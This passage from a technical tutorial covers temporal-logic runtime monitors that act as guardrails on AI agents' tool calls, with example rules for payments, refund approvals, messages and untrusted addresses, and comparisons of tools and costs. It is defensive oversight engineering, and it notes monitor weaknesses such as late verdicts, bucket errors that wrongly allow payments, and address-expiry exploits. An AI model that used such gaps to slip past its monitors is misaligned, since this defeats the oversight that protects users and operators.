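refund(o, m) AND m > 100 AND NOT ONCE[0,30min] approve(o)
```

At event 9 the result is a table with one row, order 8 and 150, which also tells a reader what went wrong.

These tools store every intermediate result as a finite table, which negation can make impossible. On its own, NOT ONCE[0,30min] approve(o) holds for every order not approved in the last 30 minutes, including order numbers that do not exist yet. The full search avoids this problem because refund(o, m) supplies a short list of orders, and the monitor removes the approved ones. The tools therefore accept NOT inside an AND if the other part contains all the variables under the NOT. Both sides of an OR must also have the same variables, because otherwise a single payment would satisfy pay(a, m) OR approve(o) for every order.

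Sometimes a rejection reveals an error in the rule. In an example from the MonPoly paper, a manager must approve each published report within six days. The obvious attempt is

```
publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)
```

MonPoly rejects the formula's negation because m appears only under the NOT. With FORALL in front, the formula would require every possible manager to approve the report, so for an unapproved report, infinitely many values of m would violate it. Writing EXISTS m before approve(m, r) gives the intended meaning and a finite answer. MonPoly similarly rejects the confirmation rule if it omits owner(o, c), because nothing then links the customer to the refund.

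The tools check how a formula is written, so they may reject one version of a rule and accept another with the same meaning. Huerta y Munive (2022), in *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables*, points out that one such tool rejected "at all times so far" whenever the formula contained free variables, and he defines a larger set of formulas with finite answers. He calls these formulas "safe", a term unrelated to the safety rules in the first section. The 2008 algorithm can also avoid the restriction by representing infinite tables as automata, but Basin and colleagues report in the MonPoly paper that this slows monitoring significantly.

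The tools also require a time limit, such as the 10 minutes in the confirmation rule, on every operator that refers to the future, because otherwise they might never reach a verdict. Operators that refer to the past don't need a limit for this purpose, so the address rule can use ONCE without one.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The need for a time limit on the future comes from the rules themselves, not from particular tools. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) study which timed rules any monitor could decide. They call a rule violation-monitorable if some monitor detects every violation after finitely many events and never raises a false alarm, and they define satisfaction-monitorable the same way for compliance. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" is neither, because a missing grant could still come and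 a new request could still go unanswered. With a time limit on the grant, a monitor can detect violations but still cannot confirm compliance.

They also give a test that a rule author can apply to the text of a formula. Every UNTIL without a time limit must be under an odd number of NOTs, which is enough for the rule to be violation monitorable. The rule author first expands EVENTUALLY φ to TRUE UNTIL φ, and ALWAYS φ to NOT EVENTUALLY NOT φ. The ALWAYS at the front of the confirmation rule then contains an unlimited UNTIL under one NOT, which passes. The EVENTUALLY for the message has a limit of 10 minutes, so it doesn't count. Without that limit, the formula would fail because this EVENTUALLY is under an even number of NOTs.

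One time limit in a formula may not be enough. Consider a rule that each refund needs a message within 10 minutes, and that the customer must eventually reply to it:

```
ALWAYS (refund IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,10min] (message AND EVENTUALLY reply))
```

A monitor can detect a missing message but never a missing reply. Amara and colleagues show that a formula of this form is neither violation monitorable nor satisfaction monitorable. Their results cover a finite list of action names without variables, so the test applies to the timing in the confirmation rule but not to the variable that stands for the customer. The other four rules refer only to the past, so a monitor can detect any violation when the agent requests the call.

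Even when a monitor is certain to detect a violation, it may do so later than necessary. Suppose that at 09:59:30 an agent that sends its messages by email still has to message six customers by 10:00. The email rate rule allows at most five emails in the remaining 30 seconds, so the agent is certain to break either this rule or the deadline. An MFOTL monitor would report nothing until the agent sent a sixth email or missed the deadline.

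An anticipatory monitor would report the problem at once, because it takes into account every possible continuation of the trace. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must always keep the cheapest concert ticket it has been offered. If a rule requires the agent to end up with a particular €100 ticket, that rule can no longer be satisfied once the agent bookmarks a cheaper one. Even simple arithmetic makes this kind of monitoring undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every rule. Gianola and colleagues identify restricted classes of rules for which it is possible, including some that combine linear arithmetic with lookups in a read-only database, as the ticket example does.

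## Evaluating the rule as events arrive

MonPoly keeps partial results in tables and updates them with each event, so it doesn't have to reread the whole log before every call, which would get slower as the log grew. VeriMon, another monitor, closely follows MonPoly's algorithm. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved that VeriMon's answers agree with the definition of the logic. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

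The algorithm splits a formula into subformulas and evaluates the innermost ones first. Each subformula gets a table with one column per free variable and one row for each combination of values that makes it true at the current event. For the spending rule, the search for violations is

```
(s <- SUM m; a  ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, m, id)) AND s > 1000
```

| Subformula | Rows in its table | Kept for the next event |
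|---|---|---|
| pay(a, m, id) | the payment in the current event, if there is one | nothing |
| ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, m, id) | all payments in the past 24 hours | the rows and their time-stamps |
| s <- SUM m; a … | one total per account | nothing in the basic version |
| … AND s > 1000 | accounts over the limit | nothing |

The monitor only has to store rows for ONCE, because it can compute the other three tables from the current event and those rows. If the last table is empty, the rule holds.

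### The spending rule, event by event

When an event arrives, the monitor drops the rows that have left the 24-hour window, adds the new payment and computes the totals. In the run below, each payment's identifier matches its event number in the example log.

| Event | Time | Stored rows | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00 | p1 (A, 400) | 400 | – |
| 2 | Mon 09:05 | p1 (A, 400), p2 (B, 700) | 400 | 700 |
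| 3 | Mon 15:00 | p1 (A, 400), p2 (B, 700), p3 (A, 500) | 900 | 700 |
| 4 | Mon 15:10 | p1 (A, 400), p2 (B, 700), p3 (A, 500) | 900 | 700 |
| 5, during the check | Tue 08:30 | p1 (A, 400), p2 (B, 700), p3 (A, 500), p5 (A, 200) | 1,100 | 700 |
| 5, after the block | Tue 08:30 | p1 (A, 400), p2 (B, 700), p3 (A, 500) | 900 | 700 |
| 6 | Tue 09:30 | p3 (A, 500), p6 (A, 400) | 900 | – |

At event 5 the violation table contains one row, with account A and the total 1,100, so the guardrail blocks the call and must then remove p5. The published algorithm has no step for removing an event. However, VeriMon's update function takes the old state and an event and returns a new state, so a guardrail built on it can keep the old state until it decides whether to block the call, and discard the new state if it does.

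At event 6 the monitor drops p1 and p2. Both had left the window before 09:30 but stayed in memory because no event had arrived since. The delay is harmless because the monitor always drops old rows before it adds up the rest.

### The approval rule and joins

For the approval rule, the monitor evaluates `refund(o, m) AND m > 100 AND NOT ONCE[0,30min] approve(o)`. At event 8, it stores the approval of order 7 with the time 09:40. At event 9, the table for `refund(o, m)` has one row, with `o = 8` and `m = 150`, which passes the test `m > 100`. The monitor then compares this row with the stored approvals.

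For AND, the monitor computes a join, which combines rows from two tables if they have the same values in every shared column. For AND NOT, it computes an anti-join, which keeps the rows of the first table that have no match in the second. Here the shared column is o. The only stored approval is for order 7, so the row for order 8 has no match and stays in the result as a violation.

The propositional version of the rule fails at this step because it has no variables. Its tables therefore have no columns to compare, so any approval matches any refund.

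SINCE needs one more step than ONCE. For the rule with revocations, (NOT revoke(o)) SINCE[0,30min] approve(o), the monitor first drops approvals more than 30 minutes old. It then performs the extra step, an anti-join that removes every order the current event revokes, and finally adds any new approval. If the interval started at five minutes to impose a waiting period, the monitor would also store approvals that were still too recent to count.

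VeriMon's basic version handles a revocation by searching every stored table for the order. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, presents an extended version, VeriMon+, that avoids this search. VeriMon+ keeps an index of the latest time in the interval at which each order was validly approved. A revocation deletes the order from this index and leaves the stored tables unchanged. A second index records when each order's current period of continuous validity began, so that an old approval can't put a revoked order back in the first index.

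Joins in the approval rule take little computation because one of the tables holds only the current event. They can take much more when a rule combines several large tables. For example, joining three tables of about 2,000 rows each can produce a result of about 3,000 rows, even though joining any two of them first produces about a million. VeriMon+ avoids the large intermediate table by building the result a few columns at a time and checking all the relevant tables at each step.

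An operator without a time limit needs no time-stamps. For the address rule, the monitor stores each untrusted address once, so fetching the same page again adds nothing. For a class of formulas without sums, Basin and colleagues proved in 2008 that the number of stored rows is at most polynomial in the number of distinct values seen so far, however long the monitor has run. The proof assumes a fixed limit on how many consecutive time-points can share a time-stamp. The address table can still grow under this bound, since every new address is a new value.

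### Updating a sum without rescanning the window

The basic algorithm recomputes every total at each event. If a company makes 100,000 payments a day, each new call requires about 100,000 additions. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster method for aggregations over ONCE. The monitor keeps the totals between events, adds an amount when its row enters the window and subtracts it when the row leaves. Event 6 then takes three operations: subtract 400 from A, subtract 700 from B and add 400 to A. Counts work the same way, and the monitor can compute an average from a sum and a count.

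The monitor must also keep a row until every event supporting it has left the window. Suppose a rule limits the number of different addresses an agent may email in 60 seconds, and the agent emails the same address at 10:00:00 and 10:00:40. The first email leaves the window at 10:01:00, but the address still counts because of the second. The monitor therefore stores how many events in the window support each row. When an event leaves, the monitor updates the total only if that number reaches zero. In the spending rule, every payment has its own identifier, so each row has only one supporting event.

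Incremental updates are faster but easier to get wrong. Basin and colleagues compared the two programs on random formulas and traces and found a bug in MonPoly that affected some aggregations over windows that exclude the current moment. MonPoly's specialised code made an incorrect update when rows left the window. Anyone who writes a similar counter by hand should test it on rows that expire as well as rows that arrive. Amounts should be in whole cents, because repeatedly adding and subtracting floating-point numbers accumulates rounding errors.

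A maximum is harder to maintain than a sum. Suppose the window contains payments of 400, 500, 200 and 300, in that order, and a rule depends on the largest. When the 400 leaves, the maximum is still 500. When the 500 leaves, the monitor has to find the largest remaining payment, which it can't do by subtraction. *In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time* (Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider, 2020) describes operations like this, which have no inverse, as difficult to support efficiently.

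The monitor can store, for each payment, the maximum from that payment to the end of the list. For the four payments above, these are 500, 500, 300 and 300. When a payment leaves, the next stored number is the maximum of those that remain. The monitor keeps a separate maximum for payments that arrive later, and the overall maximum is the larger of the two. Once all four payments have left, it computes a new list from the later ones. This method takes a constant number of steps per payment on average, but an update that rebuilds the list takes longer. Tangwongsan and colleagues' algorithm, DABA, spreads the rebuilding over many updates so that each one takes a constant number of steps. A newer variant stores n + 2 partial results for a window of n items, instead of 2n.

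MonPoly instead stores partial results in a tree and reuses the branches that lie entirely inside the new window. Heimes, Traytel and Schneider (2025) proved in *Formalization of an Algorithm for Greedily Computing Associative Aggregations on Sliding Windows* that this method gives correct results for any associative operation, meaning one where the grouping of the operands doesn't matter. Examples are maximum and the union of tables that MonPoly computes for ONCE. Any of these methods is probably fast enough for an agent guardrail, since a language model usually takes far longer to produce a call than a computer takes to scan a few thousand numbers.

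### Why rules about the future delay the verdict

Only the confirmation rule refers to the future, so it is the only one of the five whose verdict has to wait. Its search for violations is

```
refund(o, m) AND owner(o, c) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,10min] message(c)
```

Suppose the agent refunds Kim at 10:00 and Lee at 10:01, then sends Kim a message at 10:04. The next event is at 10:15. For each event in the past 10 minutes, VeriMon stores a table of customers who have received a message since that event. The message at 10:04 adds Kim to the tables for both refunds. VeriMon evaluates a refund only when it receives a time-stamp more than 10 minutes after the refund, even if the customer has already received a message. At 10:15 both refunds are old enough, so VeriMon evaluates them in order and reports Lee.

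Lee's deadline was 10:11, so the report is four minutes late. MonPoly and VeriMon get the time only from their input, and nothing arrived in between. The application can fix this by sending a time-stamp every few seconds, even when there are no events.

A future operator can also delay the results of rules that don't contain one. When a formula combines two parts with AND or OR, the monitor waits for the slower part's results and queues the faster part's results until then. If one formula combines the approval and confirmation rules, the monitor doesn't report a refund made without approval at 10:00 until after 10:10, when the money has already gone. Each rule should have its own monitor, or at least the rules about the past should be separate from those about the future.

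### Three other ways to store the past

Other monitors replace the time-stamped tables with decision diagrams, collections of small automata or equations over streams. The table shows what each method stores and which of the five rules it suits.

| Method | What it stores | Rules it handles naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Finite tables (MonPoly) | time-stamped rows for each temporal operator | all five, with a delay for the confirmation rule |
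| Decision diagrams (DejaVu) | a number for each value seen, and a diagram for each subformula | address rule |
| One automaton per combination of values (JavaMOP, quantified event automata) | the current state for each combination | address and approval rules, and the confirmation rule if a timer supplies events |
| Stream equations (Lola and its successors) | a few recent values of each stream | email rate rule, and the spending rule in the successors |

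A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a graph that tests the bits of a number one at a time and ends in "true" or "false". DejaVu gives each new value the next free number and represents a set of values as a BDD over the bits of their numbers. This lets it handle values that are not necessarily bounded or known in advance, which *First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs* describes as the fundamental problem.

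Suppose the first 1,024 addresses in a run all come from untrusted pages, and DejaVu uses 20-bit numbers. It numbers these addresses 0 to 1,023, so the diagram only has to test whether the ten highest bits are zero. This takes ten nodes, whereas MonPoly would store 1,024 rows. A set with no such pattern can need a much larger diagram. To evaluate ONCE when another untrusted address arrives, DejaVu combines the old diagram with one for the new number.

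To negate a subformula, DejaVu swaps "true" and "false" at the ends of the diagram. It reserves one number for all the values it has not yet seen, so it can represent "every address that no untrusted page has contained". MonPoly would need an infinite table for that set, so it rejects NOT in some places where DejaVu can accept it.

The numbers record only the order in which values arrived, so adding them does not give the total amount spent, and the method is a poor fit for the spending rule. The version that Schneider and colleagues tested in 2019 also had no time bounds, so it could match an approval to its order but could not make the approval expire after 30 minutes. Later work on DejaVu added time bounds by storing elapsed time in extra bits.

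**One automaton per combination of values.** Parametric monitoring divides the trace into slices, one for each combination of values, and runs a copy of a small automaton on each slice. For the approval rule, event 8 goes to the automaton for order 7 and moves it to "approved". Event 9 goes to the automaton for order 8, which is still in its starting state, so the monitor blocks the refund. The monitor uses an index to find the right automaton without searching through all of them.

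An event may contain only some of the values in a combination. In the confirmation rule, each automaton belongs to an order and a customer, but message(Kim) contains only the customer. The monitor has to update the automaton for each of Kim's orders that is waiting for a message, so it needs a second index, keyed by customer.

JavaMOP, which monitors Java programs, can delete an automaton once the program holds no references to the objects that automaton tracks, because no later event can involve them. Agent guardrails rarely have such a signal, because a value such as an order number is text that the agent can use again at any time. The rule's author therefore has to choose when to delete each automaton. The approval rule's automaton can be deleted 30 minutes after the last approval, but an automaton that tracks an address from an untrusted page should never be deleted.

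Quantified event automata add variables, conditions and assignments to this design. The automaton for an account can keep a running total and allow a payment only if the total stays at or below $1,000. That is enough to enforce a lifetime cap. For the spending rule, the automaton would also need a list of recent payments and code to remove the old ones, so the rule's author would have to write by hand much of what ONCE and SUM do in MonPoly.

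**Equations over streams.** In Lola, a rule is a set of equations that compute output streams from input streams. Each equation gives a stream's current value in terms of other current values and values at fixed distances in the past or future. A lifetime total of all payments is

```
total := total[-1, 0] + amount
```

where total[-1, 0] is the previous total, or 0 at the first payment. The monitor stores only that previous total. References to future values delay the output, as future operators do in MFOTL.

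The email rate rule also takes one line. If the input is a stream of sent emails followed by the new request, with times in seconds from the start of the run, the equation is

```
ok := time - time[-5, -60] >= 60
```

Here time[-5, -60] is the time of the email five places earlier, or −60 if there is none. The sixth email is acceptable only if at least 60 seconds have passed since the first. The monitor stores five timestamps, which hold the same information as the five clocks of a timed automaton.

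The original Lola is less suitable for the spending rule because, as Basin and colleagues point out, it has no grouping, so an author would have to write a separate equation for every account. Lola 2.0 removes this restriction by creating a copy of a stream for each new value, and RTLola adds windows measured in real time. With both features, an author can define one sliding total, and the monitor will create a copy for each account. These copies use memory, as MonPoly's rows do, and the author has to specify when the monitor may delete them.

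## Choosing a monitoring tool and estimating its cost

A company that wants to enforce all five rules with one tool should start with MonPoly or VeriMon, whose languages can express all five directly. An agent usually makes a call only every few seconds, so a tool's speed generally matters only when many agents share a monitor, a rule covers months of history, or the events are operating-system calls.

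### What each tool supports

Four other tools are worth considering. WhyMon attaches a proof to each verdict (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*). PyDejaVu adds Python code to DejaVu's formulas (*Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language*, 2026). MarQ runs quantified event automata. Reelay checks past-time LTL and its timed version, MTL. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) presents a faster monitor and uses Reelay as the baseline.

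| Tool | Variables | Time bounds | Sums | Future operators | Machine-checked correctness | Signs of upkeep by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | yes | yes | yes | with a time limit | no | self-described prototype; development moved to Bitbucket |
| VeriMon | yes | yes | yes | with a time limit | yes, except the parsers | proof library lists a correction in October 2021 |
| WhyMon | yes | yes | no | with a time limit | a proved checker certifies each verdict | paper and public code from 2024 |
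| DejaVu | yes | in later versions | no | no | no | PyDejaVu builds on it |
| PyDejaVu | yes | in Python code | in Python code | no | no | published in 2026 |
| MarQ | yes | written by hand | written by hand | no | no | tool paper from 2015 |
| RTLola | yes, as copies of a stream | yes | yes | fixed distances, in the original Lola | for annotated Lola specifications | tutorial from 2024 |
| Reelay | not in plain LTL and MTL | yes | no | no | no | baseline in a 2026 benchmark |

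The last column is weak evidence that a tool is still maintained, because a paper shows only that the tool worked for its authors at the time. ETH Zurich's *MonPoly*, for example, is a prototype from an academic project, according to its project page. Before writing rules for any of these tools, a team should check when the tool's code last changed, build it and run it on one of its example logs.

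In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues also list tools related to MonPoly. StaticMon compiles each formula into its own program. TimelyMon accepts events out of order but doesn't support sums. The translator MFOTL2RANF rewrites formulas into the restricted form that MonPoly and VeriMon accept.

### Which tool suits which rule

The **spending rule** needs a sum for each account over a moving window, so MonPoly, VeriMon and RTLola are the natural choices. In PyDejaVu, Python code would keep the totals and pass the result to a formula. As with within_limit, most of the possible mistakes are in the Python code.

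The same tools can handle the email rate rule, but a company with no other rule of this kind doesn't need them. A short function that stores the times of the last five emails is easier to install and review.

WhyMon is a good choice for the **approval rule** if employees have to explain to customers why the agent couldn't issue a refund. For event 9 of the example log, its proof would show that no approval of order 8 occurred between 09:15 and 09:45. A user can click through the formula to see which part failed and at which events. The rule needs a small change first, because WhyMon's formulas can test whether a variable equals a constant but not whether it exceeds one. The application would have to record a separate event, such as large_refund(order 8), for each refund above $100.

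A version of DejaVu with time bounds can also check the approval rule. DejaVu accepts only formulas without free variables, so it reports that a refund lacked an approval but not which order the refund was for. This is inconvenient when reviewing past logs, but it matters less for a guardrail that checks one call at a time, because the call being checked is already known.

MonPoly, VeriMon and WhyMon can all express the **confirmation rule** as written. With MarQ or RTLola, the rule writer would have to model the deadline by hand, for example with a timer event that arrives 10 minutes after each refund.

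Every tool in the table except Reelay can check the **address rule** directly. DejaVu seems well suited to it because the rule has no sums or time limits, but VeriMon was much faster on a similar formula in the measurements below. Reelay suits none of the five rules on its own, but it becomes useful once other code has reduced account numbers and amounts to yes-or-no facts.

### What a correctness proof covers

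VeriMon's proof covers the code that evaluates formulas, which is about 10,000 lines of generated OCaml. *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* notes that the proof doesn't cover the programs that read the formula and the log. If the log reader misread an amount, the proven code would evaluate the formula using the wrong number.

The definition that the code has to match can also be wrong. The public record for VeriMon's proof, *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, lists a correction to the median calculation. The proof had not revealed the mistake, presumably because the mistake was in the definition.

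WhyMon produces a proof with each verdict, and a separate program checks it. Lima and colleagues have proved that this checker is sound, but nobody has proved the monitor itself correct. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues let users add assumptions and assertions to a Lola specification and then prove that the specification satisfies them. This addresses a different risk, that the rule is wrong even though the monitor evaluates it correctly.

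Unverified tools do contain errors. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) describes the first version of VeriMon and reports that comparing its output with that of faster tools on random inputs revealed several errors in those tools. Zingg and colleagues later found that DejaVu crashed on two formulas until they gave the variables in a rule's definition the same names as in its uses.

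A company can use the same method with little extra work by running MonPoly in front of the agent during the day, then running VeriMon on the day's log at night and investigating any difference between their results. VeriMon uses MonPoly's parsers, so one formula file works for both, but the comparison can't detect mistakes in those parsers.

### What drives the cost

The monitor stores a row for each event still inside a rule's time window. The approval rule keeps approvals for 30 minutes, so a company with 10,000 approvals spread evenly over a day would have about 208 rows in memory. Extending the spending rule's window from 24 hours to 30 days multiplies its rows by 30.

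For rules without sums, the number of distinct values is often a better guide to memory use than the number of events, because repeated values add no rows.

Joins between two stored tables take the most computation. Suppose a rule pairs every approval with every refund for the same customer in the past month. A customer with 40 of each produces 1,600 pairs, and the monitor may recompute them at every event.

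**A ONCE operator without a time limit** needs a table that never shrinks. If a company's agents find 5,000 new addresses a day on untrusted pages, the address rule's table reaches about 1.8 million rows in a year. At 100 bytes per row, that is only about 180 MB, which is manageable, but someone has to plan for the growth. Deleting old addresses would save memory, but an attacker could then plant an address and wait for its deletion, after which it would work.

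The amount of work a monitor does depends partly on how often it evaluates its formula. A general monitor does some work at every time-point, even if the event is irrelevant to the rule. The application can avoid much of this work by sending each monitor only the events that its formula mentions. For example, the spending monitor needs payments but not web searches.

### An estimate for the spending rule

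Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and each makes 50 payments a day. The monitor then stores 500,000 rows for the 24-hour window, one per payment. With eight bytes each for the account, amount, payment identifier and time, a compact table takes 16 MB. A monitor that stores each value as a separate object may need several times as much, which is still a small amount of memory for a server.

The company averages 5.8 payments a second. If the monitor recomputed every total from the stored rows, and adding one row took 100 nanoseconds, each payment would take 50 milliseconds to check. These checks would occupy the monitor about 29% of the time on average, and it could fall behind in a busy hour. Updating the totals incrementally takes a tiny fraction of the 50 milliseconds.

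The company could also split the accounts for this rule across several monitors, because one account's total never depends on another's. With 16 monitors, each would store about 31,250 rows. A company-wide email limit can't be split this way, but its monitor has to store only five timestamps.

### Saving rows with time buckets

The monitor can store one total per account for each hour instead of a row for each payment. A 24-hour window touches at most 25 clock hours, so each account needs at most 25 totals. Using periods longer than an hour reduces the number of totals but makes the start of the window less precise.

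| Bucket length | Most rows for 10,000 accounts | Error at the start of the window |
|---|---|---|
| exact payments | 500,000 | none |
| 1 hour | 250,000 | up to 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 70,000 | up to 4 hours |
| 1 day | 20,000 | up to 24 hours |

Hourly buckets only halve the number of rows here. One-minute buckets would save almost nothing, because an account with 50 payments a day rarely makes two in the same minute. Buckets save more rows when accounts are busier. At 5,000 payments a day per account, the exact table would have 50 million rows, while the hourly table would still have at most 250,000.

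Precision is lost in the oldest bucket, which is usually only partly inside the window. At event 6 of the example log, the window starts at 09:30 on Monday. The bucket from 09:00 to 10:00 includes the expired $400 payment from 09:00, but the monitor stores only the bucket's total. If it counts the whole bucket, account A's total is $1,300 and the monitor wrongly blocks the payment at event 6. The false block lasts until 10:00, when the entire bucket has left the window.

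If the monitor ignores the oldest bucket, it handles event 6 correctly but can miss violations. If the first payment had been made at 09:45 on Monday, it would still have been inside the window at event 6. The true total would have been $1,300, but the monitor would have calculated $900 and allowed the payment. Counting the whole bucket is safer for a hard limit.

A company can also keep the exact payments in a database and use the buckets as a filter. If the total is within the limit with the oldest bucket included, the monitor allows the payment. If the total is over the limit even without that bucket, it blocks the payment. Otherwise, it reads one hour of that account's payments from the database. The verdicts are exact and the table in memory stays small, but the database still has to store every payment.

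### Published measurements

The studies below used different machines, formulas and logs, so their figures indicate orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the tools. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues ran MonPoly on logs from a large distributed system. Lima and colleagues compared WhyMon with MonPoly on a log of about 5 million time-points from a Nokia study of mobile phone data. Zingg and colleagues compared VeriMon with DejaVu on generated traces. A dash means the study gives no figure for that formula.

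| Study | Monitor | Formula | Machine | Average time per event | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin and colleagues | MonPoly | more than two server reboots per data centre in 30 minutes | two 16-core AMD EPYC 7302, 512 GiB | 3.5 ms | 11 MiB |
| Lima and colleagues | MonPoly | a deletion in one database must follow in another within a minute | Apple M1, 16 GB | 0.014 ms | – |
| Lima and colleagues | WhyMon | the same | the same | 0.21 ms | – |
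| Zingg and colleagues | VeriMon | a pair of values has occurred at any earlier time | Intel Core i5-4200U, 8 GB | 0.05 ms for 10,000 events | – |
| Zingg and colleagues | DejaVu | the same | the same | 10 ms for 4,000 events | – |

Several of these formulas resemble the agent rules. The reboot limit is the email rate rule with a separate count for each data centre, and the deletion rule has the same structure as the confirmation rule. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds to check the Nokia log and MonPoly took 70 seconds, so the explanations made checking about 15 times slower. WhyMon still took only a fifth of a millisecond per event, so an agent's user would not notice the difference.

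The formula that Zingg and colleagues used is close to the address rule, since both look up current values in a table of everything seen before. On that formula, VeriMon processed 10,000 events in half a second, while DejaVu took 41 seconds for 4,000 events and exceeded the two-minute limit for 8,000. DejaVu was faster on a recursive rule that traces which process started which. It took 8 seconds for 800 events, while VeriMon took 65 because it updated a growing table of ancestor pairs at every event. Because the faster tool depends on the formula, a team should test its own formula before choosing between them.

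VeriMon+ is faster than MonPoly on some formulas with joins that take a lot of computation, but slower on easy formulas, because it spends much of its time converting data between the proved code and the parsers. The 2015 study that added aggregations to MonPoly's language compared MonPoly with SQL queries and with STREAM, a system for querying data streams, and found its performance competitive.

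None of these measurements covers 500,000 payments in a 24-hour window. A company with that volume should generate a synthetic day of payments and measure the slowest checks as well as the average, because an agent has to wait for each check.

### What happened on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a public blockchain platform with more than 1,200 machines, which together write about 1,500 log entries a second. Basin and colleagues wrote eight rules for it, but four needed debugging messages that the production system doesn't log. MonPoly could keep up with two of the other four.

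The test used three hours of production logs. A preprocessor discarded irrelevant entries and turned 16.9 million log entries into 1.55 million events, or about 144 a second. The two rules the program checked fast enough to keep up were the reboot limit and a ban on log entries marked as errors. On a stored copy of the log, checking took 3.5 milliseconds per event for the reboot limit and 3.9 for the error ban, including preprocessing. At 144 events a second, checking the error ban would keep the program busy about 56% of the time. Delays rose during bursts but did not grow over the three hours.

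Preprocessing accounts for perhaps 0.8 milliseconds of these figures, because each event required reading about 11 log entries at 0.07 milliseconds each. Much of the rest probably comes from the part of each formula that determines which machines currently belong to the platform. This may explain why MonPoly needed only 0.014 milliseconds per event on the Nokia log.

One of the rules that failed compared each machine's logging rate with the median for its group. Its formula had 54 operators as written, but 1,098 once every definition was expanded. MonPoly kept up for about 13 minutes, until the first burst of events, and then fell steadily behind. The researchers stopped the run when the delay reached 10 minutes.

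The other rule that failed prohibits connections between machines that have not been in the same group during the past 15 minutes. MonPoly fell behind on it immediately, although the rule looks much simpler and its expanded formula has only 39 operators. Checking the rule requires the membership table as it was at every moment in those 15 minutes, so the monitor stores many copies of a large table that rarely changes. The number of operators is therefore a poor predictor of how much time and memory a rule needs.

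An agent rule can have the same problem. Suppose refunds are allowed only for customers who held a premium account at some point in the past 30 days. If the formula applies ONCE[0,30d] to the current list of premium customers, the monitor adds the whole list to its window at every event. Recording only when customers join and leave takes far less memory, but the formula must then also cover customers who joined more than 30 days ago and still have the account.

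Running several monitors in parallel reduced the delays, but both failed rules were still too slow. Basin and colleagues suspect that each monitor still had to process nearly every time-point. They attribute the slowness to repeated table operations, future operators and the way MonPoly evaluates named definitions.

Writing the rules also took considerable work. Engineers had to add information to log messages, and they abandoned some rules because logging the necessary events was infeasible. Routine edits to log messages also broke the preprocessor. Agent developers have an easier start because a tool call already has a name and separate arguments. But the team found more kinds of real bugs while drafting the rules than while monitoring with the finished ones.

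### Checking many rules at once

Companies usually have more than five rules, and separate monitors repeat work when rules have parts in common. Demir and Ulus's LoomRV avoids this by compiling many past-time rules into one graph and storing each shared part once. For example, "p and q held together in the last 10 steps" and "p and q have always held together" both contain "p and q". Separate monitors need eight nodes for these two rules, while LoomRV needs five. It still gives a separate verdict for each rule, so a guardrail can report which one the agent broke.

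On an Intel Core i7-10750H laptop processor, LoomRV checked 30 rules over a million steps in 0.80 seconds, or less than a microsecond per step for all 30 rules together. Thirty separate Reelay monitors took 9.34 seconds. LoomRV's memory use also has a limit, however long the trace becomes, and the program can calculate that limit in advance from the number of nodes and the longest time bound.

Much of the gain came from reading the input only once. In a test with ten rules that had little in common, the combined monitor was 3.2 times as fast as ten separate LoomRV monitors when the input was JSON text. With a compact binary format, which is much quicker to read, the combined monitor was only 1.5 times as fast. This suggests that any guardrail with several monitors could save time by parsing each tool call once and passing the result to all of them.

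LoomRV handles only yes-or-no facts, so it can't store account numbers or add up payments. If ordinary code first computes facts such as within_limit, LoomRV could then evaluate a long list of rules about order and timing. For rules with variables, VeriMon can avoid repeated work by naming a subformula the rules share and evaluating it once. But named subformulas were among the causes of MonPoly's slowness on the Internet Computer, so a team should measure their effect before relying on them.

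### When cost matters for agents

An agent that makes a call every five seconds produces 0.2 events a second. If a monitor takes 4 milliseconds per event, roughly what the slower of the two successful Internet Computer rules took, it could process 250 events a second, enough for 1,250 such agents if their calls arrive evenly. The monitor would add 4 milliseconds to a step in which the model often takes seconds to respond. For one agent or a few dozen, the choice of tool should depend on which rules it can express and how easily the team can review them.

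With thousands of agents behind one monitor, bursts become the main concern. If 1,000 agents each request a payment at 09:00 and the monitor takes 4 milliseconds per check, the last agent waits four seconds. Splitting the work by account shortens the queue. *Scalable Offline Monitoring* (Basin et al., 2014) describes an offline check in which researchers divided two years of Google's logs, more than 26 billion events, among 1,000 machines and finished in a few hours.

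Long retention makes restarts slow. To enforce a 30-day spending limit for the company in the estimate, the monitor has to keep 15 million payments, which take up 480 MB in the compact format. Replaying them after a crash takes 12.5 minutes at 0.05 milliseconds per event and almost 17 hours at 4 milliseconds. The agent can't safely make payments during the replay, so the monitor should save its tables regularly and replay only the events since the last save.

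System calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, arrive much faster than tool calls. A single tool call to build a piece of software may open thousands of files. If the build makes 20,000 system calls a second, a monitor that takes 4 milliseconds per call would need 80 seconds to check one second of activity. At LoomRV's speed in the 30-rule test, the same check would take 16 milliseconds, but only for rules about yes-or-no facts. A practical design first filters system calls with simple code, then sends the first-order monitor only the few relevant to its rules, such as a connection to a new address or a write outside the project's folder.

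## Intercepting a call and stopping it

A monitor can prevent a violation only if the application waits for its verdict before running the tool. The application can handle each call in five steps:

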